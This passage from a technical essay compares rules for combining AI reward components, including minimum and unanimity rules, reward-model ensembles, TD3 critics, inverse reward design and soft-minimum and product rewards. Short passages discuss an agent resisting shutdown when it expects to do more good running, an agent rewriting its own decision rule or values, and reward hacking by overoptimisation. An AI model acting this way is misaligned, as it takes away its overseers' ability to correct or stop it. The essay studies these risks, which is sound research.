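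The two versions of the minimum rule also give up different premises of Harsanyi's argument for adding. The highest-minimum rule ranks every pair of options but violates independence, while Bewley's rule satisfies independence but can leave some pairs unranked. Harsanyi's theorem requires the overall ranking to have both properties, so it doesn't force a designer who uses either version to switch to a weighted sum.

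Inertia makes the outcome depend on the order of the offers. Suppose the agent starts from doing nothing and treats each plan it accepts as the new status quo. If the careful plan is offered first, the agent accepts it and then refuses the minimal plan, which would reduce its progress. If the minimal plan is offered first, the agent accepts it and then refuses the careful plan, which scores half a point worse on side effects.

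In return, nobody can exploit the agent by offering it a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. Without inertia, it might swap the careful plan for the minimal one and then swap that for a slightly worse version of the careful plan, because neither swap goes against its preferences. With inertia, it refuses the first swap. The agent loses this protection if the designer keeps the thresholds at zero instead of raising them to the current plan's values, because the worse version of the careful plan still passes.

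### Wentworth's committees

In 2019, John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that unanimity is a general way to represent consistent but incomplete preferences. In his example, a two-member committee chooses pizza, and both members must agree to any change. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but it will swap either for a pizza with both toppings.

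More generally, Wentworth claims that if a finite set of options has no circular preferences, one can always give each option several scores so that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher on every score. Each score represents a committee member with a veto. The smallest number of members that works is the order dimension, which is 2 for the pizzas. On this view, an agent with vetoes is no less consistent than one that maximises a single total.

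One commenter tried other arrangements and concluded that the result depended entirely on requiring unanimous agreement. For example, if the member who wants mushrooms can retaliate by having the pepperoni removed, the group's preferences change even though its members want the same things as before. Wentworth agreed that the way the members interact matters most. Another commenter asked what the committee does if it has neither pizza and must choose one. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't determine this and that it depends on the committee's internal workings. The unanimity rule also doesn't determine which action to take when several pass, so the designer uses the second rule to choose among them.

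Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem and guessed that the result would extend to members who maximise expected utility. *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) uses sets of expected-utility functions to represent the incomplete preferences of individuals and of society over gambles, and generalises Harsanyi's theorem to such preferences.

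In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, Wentworth retracted his main claim. The two argued that a committee with vetoes does worse than it could, because its members would gain by trading their vetoes away. Their example was two people who share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
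| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, which would lower his utility by 1 and raise David's by 2. David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, which would lower his utility by 1 and raise John's by 2. If both give up these vetoes and the two changes happen equally often, each gains 1 for every pair of changes. They can make the changes equally frequent by having each veto lapse only with a certain probability. Under such a contract, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and behaves as if it had a single utility function.

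An agent that can change its own decision rule could replace its reward components' vetoes with a compromise. The unanimity rule would allow this if it raised the expected value of every component. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with strongly conflicting values might have an incentive to modify or remove some of them. Byrnes wants programmers to make the AI regard its own safety mechanism as good by keeping the reward prediction for that idea positive. Similarly, a designer could add a reward component that scores any change to the decision rule as a loss, so that it vetoes the replacement.

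Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in their argument. It assumes that the two people care about future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they decide on each exchange. It also assumes that both people have the same expectations about future offers. If their expectations differed, there might be no contract that both would want to sign.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) disputes the conclusion that incomplete preferences lead to worse results. Petersen's agent chooses among whole plans and, when several are acceptable, never picks one that is strictly worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier. It might swap the careful plan for the minimal one, but it would then refuse the slightly worse version of the careful plan. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids plans that are worse by its own standards, even under uncertainty, without having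 to complete its preferences.

The agent might still gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but both options were acceptable at the start. He also proves that some sets of options remain incomparable however many choices the agent faces. For a safety rule, though, the agent's behaviour after committing to a plan matters at least as much as the options it had at the start.

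The dispute bears on whether people can switch an AI off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed giving agents incomplete preferences so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his case against more ordinary agents. If an agent ranks outcomes consistently, plans by reasoning backwards from them and doesn't care about the shutdown button for its own sake, it chooses whichever outcome it prefers. Such an agent will therefore prevent its own shutdown if it expects to do more good while running. Thornley's proposal depends on the claim that the agent's preferences will stay incomplete, which Wentworth and Lorell doubt and Petersen defends.

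### What to log

A designer who uses the minimum rule should record every component value for every action the agent considers, including the actions it rejects. From these records, the designer can calculate:

- **The approval rate of each component.** A sudden fall suggests a faulty component or a new kind of task. A rate near 100% may mean that the component no longer detects anything, which the designer can check with actions that it ought to block.
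- **The share of decisions that end in the default action.** If the default is to ask a person, the designer should also track how often the person approves the blocked action. A high share suggests that a threshold is too strict or that the person approves without reading.
- **The component that blocks each action, and whether it is the only one.** If a component blocks 200 actions and is the only objector in 180 cases, dropping it would release those 180. If it is the only objector in 5 cases, it mostly repeats what other components already detect.

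The designer can also compare the share of actions that pass with the share that would pass if the components' errors were independent. Three independent components that each approve 95% of good actions would together pass about 86%. If 94% pass, the components are rejecting mostly the same actions. The same comparison for known bad actions matters more, because it shows how much protection the additional components provide.

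Under the highest-minimum rule no component blocks anything, so the useful thing to log is which component was lowest for the chosen action and for the runner-up. If the same component is nearly always lowest, the agent is in effect maximising that component alone, and the designer should check its scale and zero point. The log can't show harms that no component measures, so someone also has to inspect a sample of the approved actions and their consequences.

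## The minimum over several estimates of one reward

A designer can also use the minimum to guard against error in a single component. Suppose five separately trained models each estimate the reward for a plan's side effects, and the designer uses the lowest estimate. If these estimates differ, at least one is wrong, whereas two different components can correctly have different values, as when a plan is good for task progress and bad for side effects.

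Averaging five predictions of one quantity, unlike averaging progress and side effects, requires no exchange rate, so the mean is a stronger alternative to the minimum here than it is when combining different components. A designer can also use a different rule at each level, for example by taking the lowest of the five side-effect predictions and then adding it to the other components in a weighted sum.

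### Why a search finds overrated answers

An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many options tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose a reward model scores 95% of bad responses correctly and badly overrates the other 5%. If the agent compares 100 bad responses with one good one, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the bad ones is overrated, in which case the agent picks a bad response. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a reward model has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation will lead to, as well as on existing data.

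With five such models and independent errors, the minimum overrates a bad response only if all five models do, which happens about three times in ten million. Across 100 bad responses, the risk of this happening at least once is about 0.003%. The mean protects less well because a single large overestimate can raise it. But if one error in ten is common to all five models, the risk under the minimum rises to 39%, because the search finds the shared errors.

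The minimum provides this protection but is too low on average. The lower of two unbiased, independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value, and the lowest of five is 1.16 below it. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, these figures are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of five is on average 0.82 standard deviations too low. Correlation also weakens the protection, because an error common to all the estimates passes through the minimum unchanged.

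If the estimates are equally uncertain for every response, the minimum lowers all scores by the same amount on average, which doesn't affect the ranking. But the minimum is noisier than the mean, so it ranks the responses less accurately. With five estimates, the minimum has a standard deviation 0.67 times that of a single estimate, compared with 0.45 for the mean.

The minimum does better when models occasionally make large errors upwards. It also favours responses that are easier to judge. If five estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for one response and 3 for another, the lowest is on average 1.16 too low for the first and 3.49 too low for the second. An agent choosing between two equally good responses will then usually pick the one on which the models agree more closely.

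The downward shift matters if the designer compares the minimum with a fixed approval threshold, because good actions will fall below it more often. It also matters if the agent uses the minimum to learn further estimates.

### Two critics in TD3

The minimum over estimates is most commonly used in algorithms such as SAC, which take the lower of two critics' values to counter overestimation. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced this method in an algorithm called TD3. Overestimation does lasting harm because a critic learns the values of earlier steps from its own estimates of later ones, which spreads the error.

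TD3 trains two critics towards the same target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' values for the next action a′ in the next state s′. The algorithm takes both values from slowly updated copies of the critics. If one critic predicts 10 and the other 7, the target uses 7.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept that taking the minimum can make the values too low. They consider this far better than values that are too high, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error. TD3 beat the best earlier methods on seven simulated control tasks, but it also delayed policy updates and smoothed the target, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the minimum alone.

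Underestimation can still build up, because each target contains the minimum from a later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a shift of 0.56 standard deviations at every step would add up to about 55 standard deviations if nothing offset it. The policy's preference for overrated actions offsets it by an amount that varies with the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers underestimation usually less dangerous, because it may slow the policy's improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the policy towards actions that only appear valuable.

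Later experiments give conflicting results on how much pessimism helps. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaced the minimum in SAC with the mean or even the maximum of the two critics. This often improved agents with a small policy network, and sometimes they beat a normal-sized agent that used the minimum. By contrast, *ADDQ* (2025) reported that its own method of correcting overestimation performed far worse than the minimum on simulated robot tasks. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a compromise called WD3, which uses a weighted mix of the minimum and the average. The minimum of two critics is a sensible starting point, but it is worth comparing with the mean on the actual task.

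### Ensembles of reward models

A group of models that estimate the same thing is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining reward models for language-model training. Mean optimisation averages their scores, and worst-case optimisation takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement, giving

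mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The three rules can choose differently, as in this invented example with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If the model that disagrees with the others is wrong each time, C is the best response and B the worst. The mean correctly ranks C first but puts B above A, because one model overrates B. The minimum correctly puts B below A but ranks C last, because one model underrates it. The variance penalty doesn't distinguish overrating from underrating, so it lowers B and C by the same 2 points.

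The variance penalty can also lower a response's penalised score when one model scores the response higher. If the fifth model lowered its score for B from 8 to 3, B's penalised score would rise from 2 to 3. The penalty's size relative to the mean also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human raters, to measure true quality. This model labelled which of two responses was better in 46,000 comparisons, which they used to train five much smaller reward models. The five were trained on identical data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels because human raters often disagree at about that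 rate.

They first tested best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were reversed. Quality never fell as n increased under worst-case optimisation or the variance penalty, but under the mean it fell at large n with the reversed labels.

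The decline in quality was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules reduced it, but they removed it only when the researchers added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that weight noticeably reduced performance. Four reward models did clearly better than three, but a fifth added little.

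These results are good evidence for using several reward models, but weaker evidence for taking the minimum. Taking the mean also produced large gains in best-of-n selection, and the variance penalty prevented the decline as effectively as the minimum did. The setting also favoured ensembles, because randomly reversed labels don't lead all five models to give high scores to the same kind of bad response.

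Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, also with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles that shared a pretraining seed with ensembles that didn't. On familiar data, all 25 models were about equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time.

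The table shows results for 3-billion-parameter reward models used to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. A larger reward model then compared each chosen output with one that the language model generated without selection.

| Reward model | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
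| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The mean beat the minimum in every pair, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall. The minimum did slightly better than the mean for summaries with the smallest reward models, possibly because those models' scores vary more. Separate pretraining helped the mean more than the minimum on both tasks, but it takes a lot of compute.

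The ensembles also failed in ways that no choice between these rules would fix. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues ran these tests with the mean, but training on the ensemble's individual members produced the same problems. If every member scores lists higher, the minimum of their scores is also higher for lists.

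They suggest that the ensemble members learn similar features and extrapolate them in the same way to unfamiliar responses. This makes agreement among them least informative where training has moved the language model furthest from the preference data.

The minimum also requires the reward models to share a zero point on each prompt. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which determine only the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 3, and another scores them 12 and 11. The first model's scores are lower for both responses, so the minimum picks the second response, and the other model's preference for the first has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their reward models with an extra term that pulls the sum of the two responses' scores in each comparison towards zero.

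### How much protection remains

Researchers have since extended the minimum to methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons, and the resulting change in the probability of each response implies a reward for it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such models and takes the lowest implied reward. Before comparing the rewards, the method subtracts an average for the same prompt from each one so that they share a zero point.

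Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists methods that share most of one network among several scoring layers, add small trainable modules to a common model, or average the parameters of several models into one. Sharing saves computation, but it also makes the estimators more likely to make the same errors.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as limits or approximations of a single expression for an uncertain reward. On this view, the three rules add no information to the estimates and differ in how pessimistically they combine them.

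Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that a shared error can't be detected from the estimates alone. Suppose five models that judge responses all give one response a score of 8. Its true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 if every judge overrates it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. The designer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a person who reads it.

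Disagreement between judges can therefore mislead in either direction. It is high when the judges make many separate errors, which averaging largely removes, and low when they all make the same one. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For panels of four, Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. They measured errors against another learned judge, however, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four, so the true number could be higher.

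They also compared the rules on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. Five judges chose among 32 responses from a small model to each of 120 problems. About 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the responses. The minimum and the variance penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9. These differences between rules are well within chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer the minimum to the mean. Five judges did slightly better than one when averaged over all possible panels.

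The minimum fails when all its estimators are wrong at once, and even the average correlation between their errors can understate this risk. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model in a group answers a question incorrectly. In one test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46. Given that correlation, a standard statistical model predicts that all the language models would fail together on 0.11% of questions, but they did so on 3.3%. The paper cautions that this method overstates the gap, and the test covered answers rather than reward scores. A designer should still count joint failures on known bad responses directly, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how many there are.

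### The worst case over plausible rewards

The differences produced by training with different random seeds may have nothing to do with what the designer forgot. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead generate alternative rewards by having the robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. A candidate reward is plausible if, in the environments the designer had in mind, the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under the candidate.

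Their example is a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The written reward doesn't penalise lava, but one with a large lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the robot can't infer which one the designer meant. It samples plausible rewards and chooses the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

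Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. A straight path takes 6 steps, 2 of them over lava, and a detour takes 10 steps. The robot considers three possible values for each lava step, which are added to the usual 1-point loss.

| Value of a lava step | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 5 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −9.3 | −10 |
| Minimum | −26 | −10 |

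The average favours the straight path, while the minimum favours the detour.

This choice depends on a common baseline. Suppose the designer sets the straight path to zero under each candidate by subtracting that path's score from the scores of both paths. The detour then scores 16, −4 and −14. Its minimum of −14 is below zero, so the robot drives straight through the lava, even though the subtraction hasn't changed which path scores higher under any candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that whichever option the designer sets to zero wins unless another is better under every candidate.

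They tried several baselines, including the robot's starting position and the average features of its behaviour in training. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The advantage of the starting position is that the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.

In the main experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This held even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of the ground. Both robots did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robot did worse because the classifier's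 output is a nonlinear function of the raw measurements, which made the inference harder.

The method handles an omission that ordinary ensembles might share, but only if some candidate reward can express what was omitted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use weighted sums of measured features as candidates, and note that the method would fail if no such sum came close to the true reward. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

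Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set of candidates. They start from a written reward and a reference policy whose behaviour the designer already knows. The candidates are all rewards that have a given correlation r with the written reward on the reference policy's behaviour. To make them comparable, the method gives every candidate the same average and the same spread on that behaviour. The agent then maximises its result under the worst candidate, which works out as

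r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

Here G is the policy's average written reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy, and D measures how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. If the true reward is among the candidates, this is the agent's minimum improvement over the reference policy, measured by the true reward in the same units.

For example, a policy with G = 2 and D = 9 has a guaranteed improvement of about 0.82 if the correlation r is 0.9. If r is 0.5, it is −0.94, so the policy could be worse than the reference even though its written reward is much higher. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departure from the reference policy. The new method optimises the worst case directly, so this is partly to be expected, but its average reward was also higher over a wide range of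 correlations.

The errors this method can account for aren't limited by a set of trained reward models. But the designer has to choose r, and can't calculate it without knowing the true reward. One way to estimate r is to have people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and compare their scores with the written reward.

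## Smooth rules between the sum and the minimum

In the server example, the plain sum picks the fast plan and the highest-minimum rule picks the minimal plan. A designer who wants the careful plan can use a rule between the two. Such rules let a gain on one component make up for a loss on another, but a point counts for more on a low component than on a high one.

### The soft minimum and the power mean

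The soft minimum of a plan's component values is

−(1/k) ln(mean of exp(−k v)),

where v stands for each value in turn and k is a positive number that the designer sets. The exponential exp(−k v) grows quickly as v falls, so low values dominate the average. The logarithm then converts the result back to the original units. With k close to zero the soft minimum is almost the average, and as k grows it approaches the minimum.

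| Plan | k = 0.01 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.19 | −2.90 | −3.78 |
| Careful | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Minimal | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast plan wins until k reaches about 0.024, the careful plan wins from there to about 1.87, and the minimal plan wins above that.

The soft minimum works like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the plan. A small gain on one component raises the soft minimum by the gain times that component's share of the total of the exponentials. For the careful plan at k = 1, the shares are 67% for side effects, 24% for obedience and 9% for progress. At k = 5, the share for side effects is 99%. A component that is d points below another has exp(kd) times the other's weight.

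With n components, the soft minimum exceeds the true minimum by at most ln(n)/k, or 0.22 points for three components at k = 5. For small k, the soft minimum is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance. Coste and colleagues' penalty for disagreement between reward models has the same form.

Unlike the minimum, the soft minimum never picks a Pareto-dominated plan, because a gain on any component raises its score a little. It can also pick compromises that no weighted sum selects. For example, at k = 1 the plans (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 0.69 and (4, 4) scores 4, so the soft minimum picks (4, 4).

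The power mean is a second family with one setting:

(mean of v^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the power mean is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product, and for large negative p it approaches the minimum. It needs positive scores, so it can't handle the fast plan's −4. Some algorithms train an agent to maximise a power mean of its expected rewards.

The soft minimum depends on the differences between scores, while the power mean depends on their ratios. Multiplying all scores by ten therefore leaves the power mean's ranking of the plans unchanged, but may change the soft minimum's ranking unless the designer also divides k by ten. Adding 5 to all scores leaves the soft minimum's ranking unchanged but may change the power mean's.

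### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

When every score lies between 0 and 1, a designer can multiply them. The product ranks options the same way as the geometric mean, so its rankings fall between those of the sum and the minimum. It ranks (1, 0.3) above (0.5, 0.5), because 0.3 is more than 0.25, while the minimum reverses that order, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. If the weaker score in the first option falls to 0.1, the product also ranks (0.5, 0.5) higher, but the sum still ranks the first option higher, at 1.1 against 1.

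Ranking options by the product of their scores doesn't depend on the unit of any component. Measuring one score in a unit a tenth the size multiplies every option's product by ten, which doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying a component by a weight doesn't change it either, so a designer who wants one component to count for more has to raise it to a power. The choice of zero point matters a great deal, because a score of zero makes the whole product zero and two negative scores have a positive product, so (−4, −4) would get 16.

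OpenAI multiplied reward components together to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which replaced training the model to either comply or refuse. OpenAI's older reasoning model, o3, had learned to judge the user's intent. It fully answered a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words.

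In the new method, one reward model scores how safe a response is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores.

- **Safety** is 1 if the response fully complies with the written content policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline, less serious violations get values in between.
- **Helpfulness** is high if the response does what the user asked. It is also high if the response helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives.

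Multiplying the two scores gives a response with a safety score of 0 a reward of 0, however helpful it is. Above 0, higher helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.4 gets only 0.4. The product therefore acts as a veto only on violations that the safety model scores at or near zero.

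Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with the old safety training and one with the new, and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. A reasoning model marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

The new version was safer than the old one on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe as the old one on harmless and malicious prompts. Its helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, it gave unsafe responses slightly more often than the old version, but they tended to be less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the old version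 and about half a point more helpful.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied. The share of responses with the lowest safety rating was a third lower for the new version.

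This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the product. The two versions also differed in the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning, which taught the new version to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. The new version's reward also gave credit for indirect help. Testing the product would require training a third version on the sum of the same two scores. The large gain on malicious prompts is also partly due to the rating scale, on which a bare refusal gets 1 and a response with suitable alternatives can get 3.

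### Adding logarithms

Ranking options by the sum of their components' logarithms gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the components, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab) and the logarithm rises with its argument. Weights on the logarithms become powers, since w₁ ln a + w₂ ln b = ln(a^w₁ b^w₂). Code that appears to use a weighted sum may therefore use a product, if its components are log-probabilities.

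The product and its logarithm can still train different models, because training maximises the average reward over many responses. Suppose one model's responses have a product of 0.9 half the time and 0.01 otherwise, while another's always have 0.3. The first model has the higher average product (0.455 against 0.3), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−1.2 against −2.4). This is because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, so it penalises occasional very bad responses more than the product does.

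In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, gave a reason for adding logarithms. They wanted a response to be good on every property, and counted it as good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference response. A reward model trained on comparisons estimates this probability as σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score, r_ref is the reference's score, and σ is the sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new reward is the logarithm of that probability, added up over the properties:

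ln σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + ln σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

If the judgements on the different properties are independent for a given response, the probabilities multiply. The sum is then the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all properties.

Which rule is right depends partly on whether the judgements are independent. If they are, the chance that a response passes all of them is the product of the individual probabilities. If they overlap as much as possible, it is the lowest of those probabilities. For example, a response with a 90% chance of being judged helpful and a 90% chance of being judged harmless has an 81% chance of both if the judgements are independent, and a 90% chance if they always coincide.

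Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. The two responses' raw scores have the same sum, because going from 90% to 99% adds as much to a raw score as going from 90% to 45% takes away. If the logarithms of the chances are added instead, training at a standard setting multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by about 1.8, the ratio of the products of their chances (0.81 to 0.45).

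The transformed reward is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens above it. If one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance, training on raw scores favours the second by a factor of ten, compared with 1.01 for transformed scores. Differences that small are mostly noise in the reward model, so flattening them also gives the language model less to exploit.

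To test the method, they trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of several weighted sums of the raw scores, counting how often a response beat the original model's median on both properties, according to a larger reward model. The transformed sum did better both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of up to 191 responses. It did better even when the language model had changed little from the original and had little chance to exploit the scores, so at least part of the gain seems to come from how the rule combines the properties. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores of its responses were also closer together.

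The reference controls where the curve bends. If it is too high, almost every response falls on the straight part and the rule becomes a plain sum again. If it is too low, the reward flattens before the responses are good, and training stops improving them. In a test on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt and got a worse result than with the raw scores. A reward model's zero can mean different things on different prompts, so they instead set each prompt's reference to an estimated percentile of the scores for the original model's responses. Lowering one property's reference shifts the training effort to the other properties, so the references act like weights.

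### Steeper losses and flatter gains

Logarithms need positive numbers, but component values are often negative. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, solved this by using a different curve on each side of zero. Their function, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), is

f(x) = ln(cx + 1) if x is above 0, and
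f(x) = 1 − exp(−cx) otherwise,

where c sets the scale. The agent transforms each component value and adds the results. On the four plans with c = 1, the careful plan gets 3.2, the minimal plan 2.7 and the fast plan −50, almost all of it from the −4 for side effects.

If the lower half is used for all values, it ranks plans exactly as the soft minimum with k = c does. It can never exceed 1, so further gains add almost nothing once a value is well above zero. The logarithm in the upper half has no upper limit, so large gains still raise the SFELLA score.

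Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA on four small grid worlds, each with one score for the task and another for avoiding damage. In BreakableBottles, an agent delivers two bottles and may drop and break one if it carries both at once. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, it can take a shortcut but should close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, it has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner. The table shows average overall performance during 5,000 rounds of learning, repeated 100 times. The thresholded method prioritizes avoiding damage until the score for that reaches a set level.

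| Task | Plain sum | Thresholded method | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

SFELLA was clearly best in BreakableBottles and slightly better than the thresholded method in two other tasks, but it failed in Sokoban. After learning, the best of the new functions performed about as well as the thresholded method. Their advantage is therefore fewer mistakes during learning, which matters for an agent that has to learn in the real world.

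The Sokoban failure came from the scale of the damage score. Multiplying that score by 10 raised SFELLA's result from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the thresholded method's, while multiplying it by 100 gave 3.76. In BreakableBottles, SFELLA's result fell from 6.54 to 4.44 with the factor of 10 and to −3.49 with the factor of 100. No single scale was best for both tasks, even though they use the same kind of damage score.

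In these tests, the agent applied the function to its predicted long-run values. When it applied the function to each reward instead, SFELLA lost its lead in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the thresholded method in Doors.

Four years later, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, used a similar curve for language models. They took the idea from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how much people benefit from a good. The first piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person, and each further piece is worth less. With the setting they chose, the transformed reward is

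ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above the threshold τ, and
β(r − τ) otherwise.

The upper half is the same as SFELLA's when τ is 0 and c is 1. The lower half is a straight line with slope β, so it is much milder than an exponential. With β = 2, a score of −4 becomes −8, where SFELLA would give −53.6. A third setting, γ, controls how quickly the upper half flattens. The upper half is the logarithm above when γ = 1 and a straight line when γ = 0.

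A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was trained on the sum of an untransformed helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. A larger Gemma model then compared the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, which made up 55% of the comparisons, the model trained with the transformed score won 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, so it became more harmless with no measurable loss of helpfulness.

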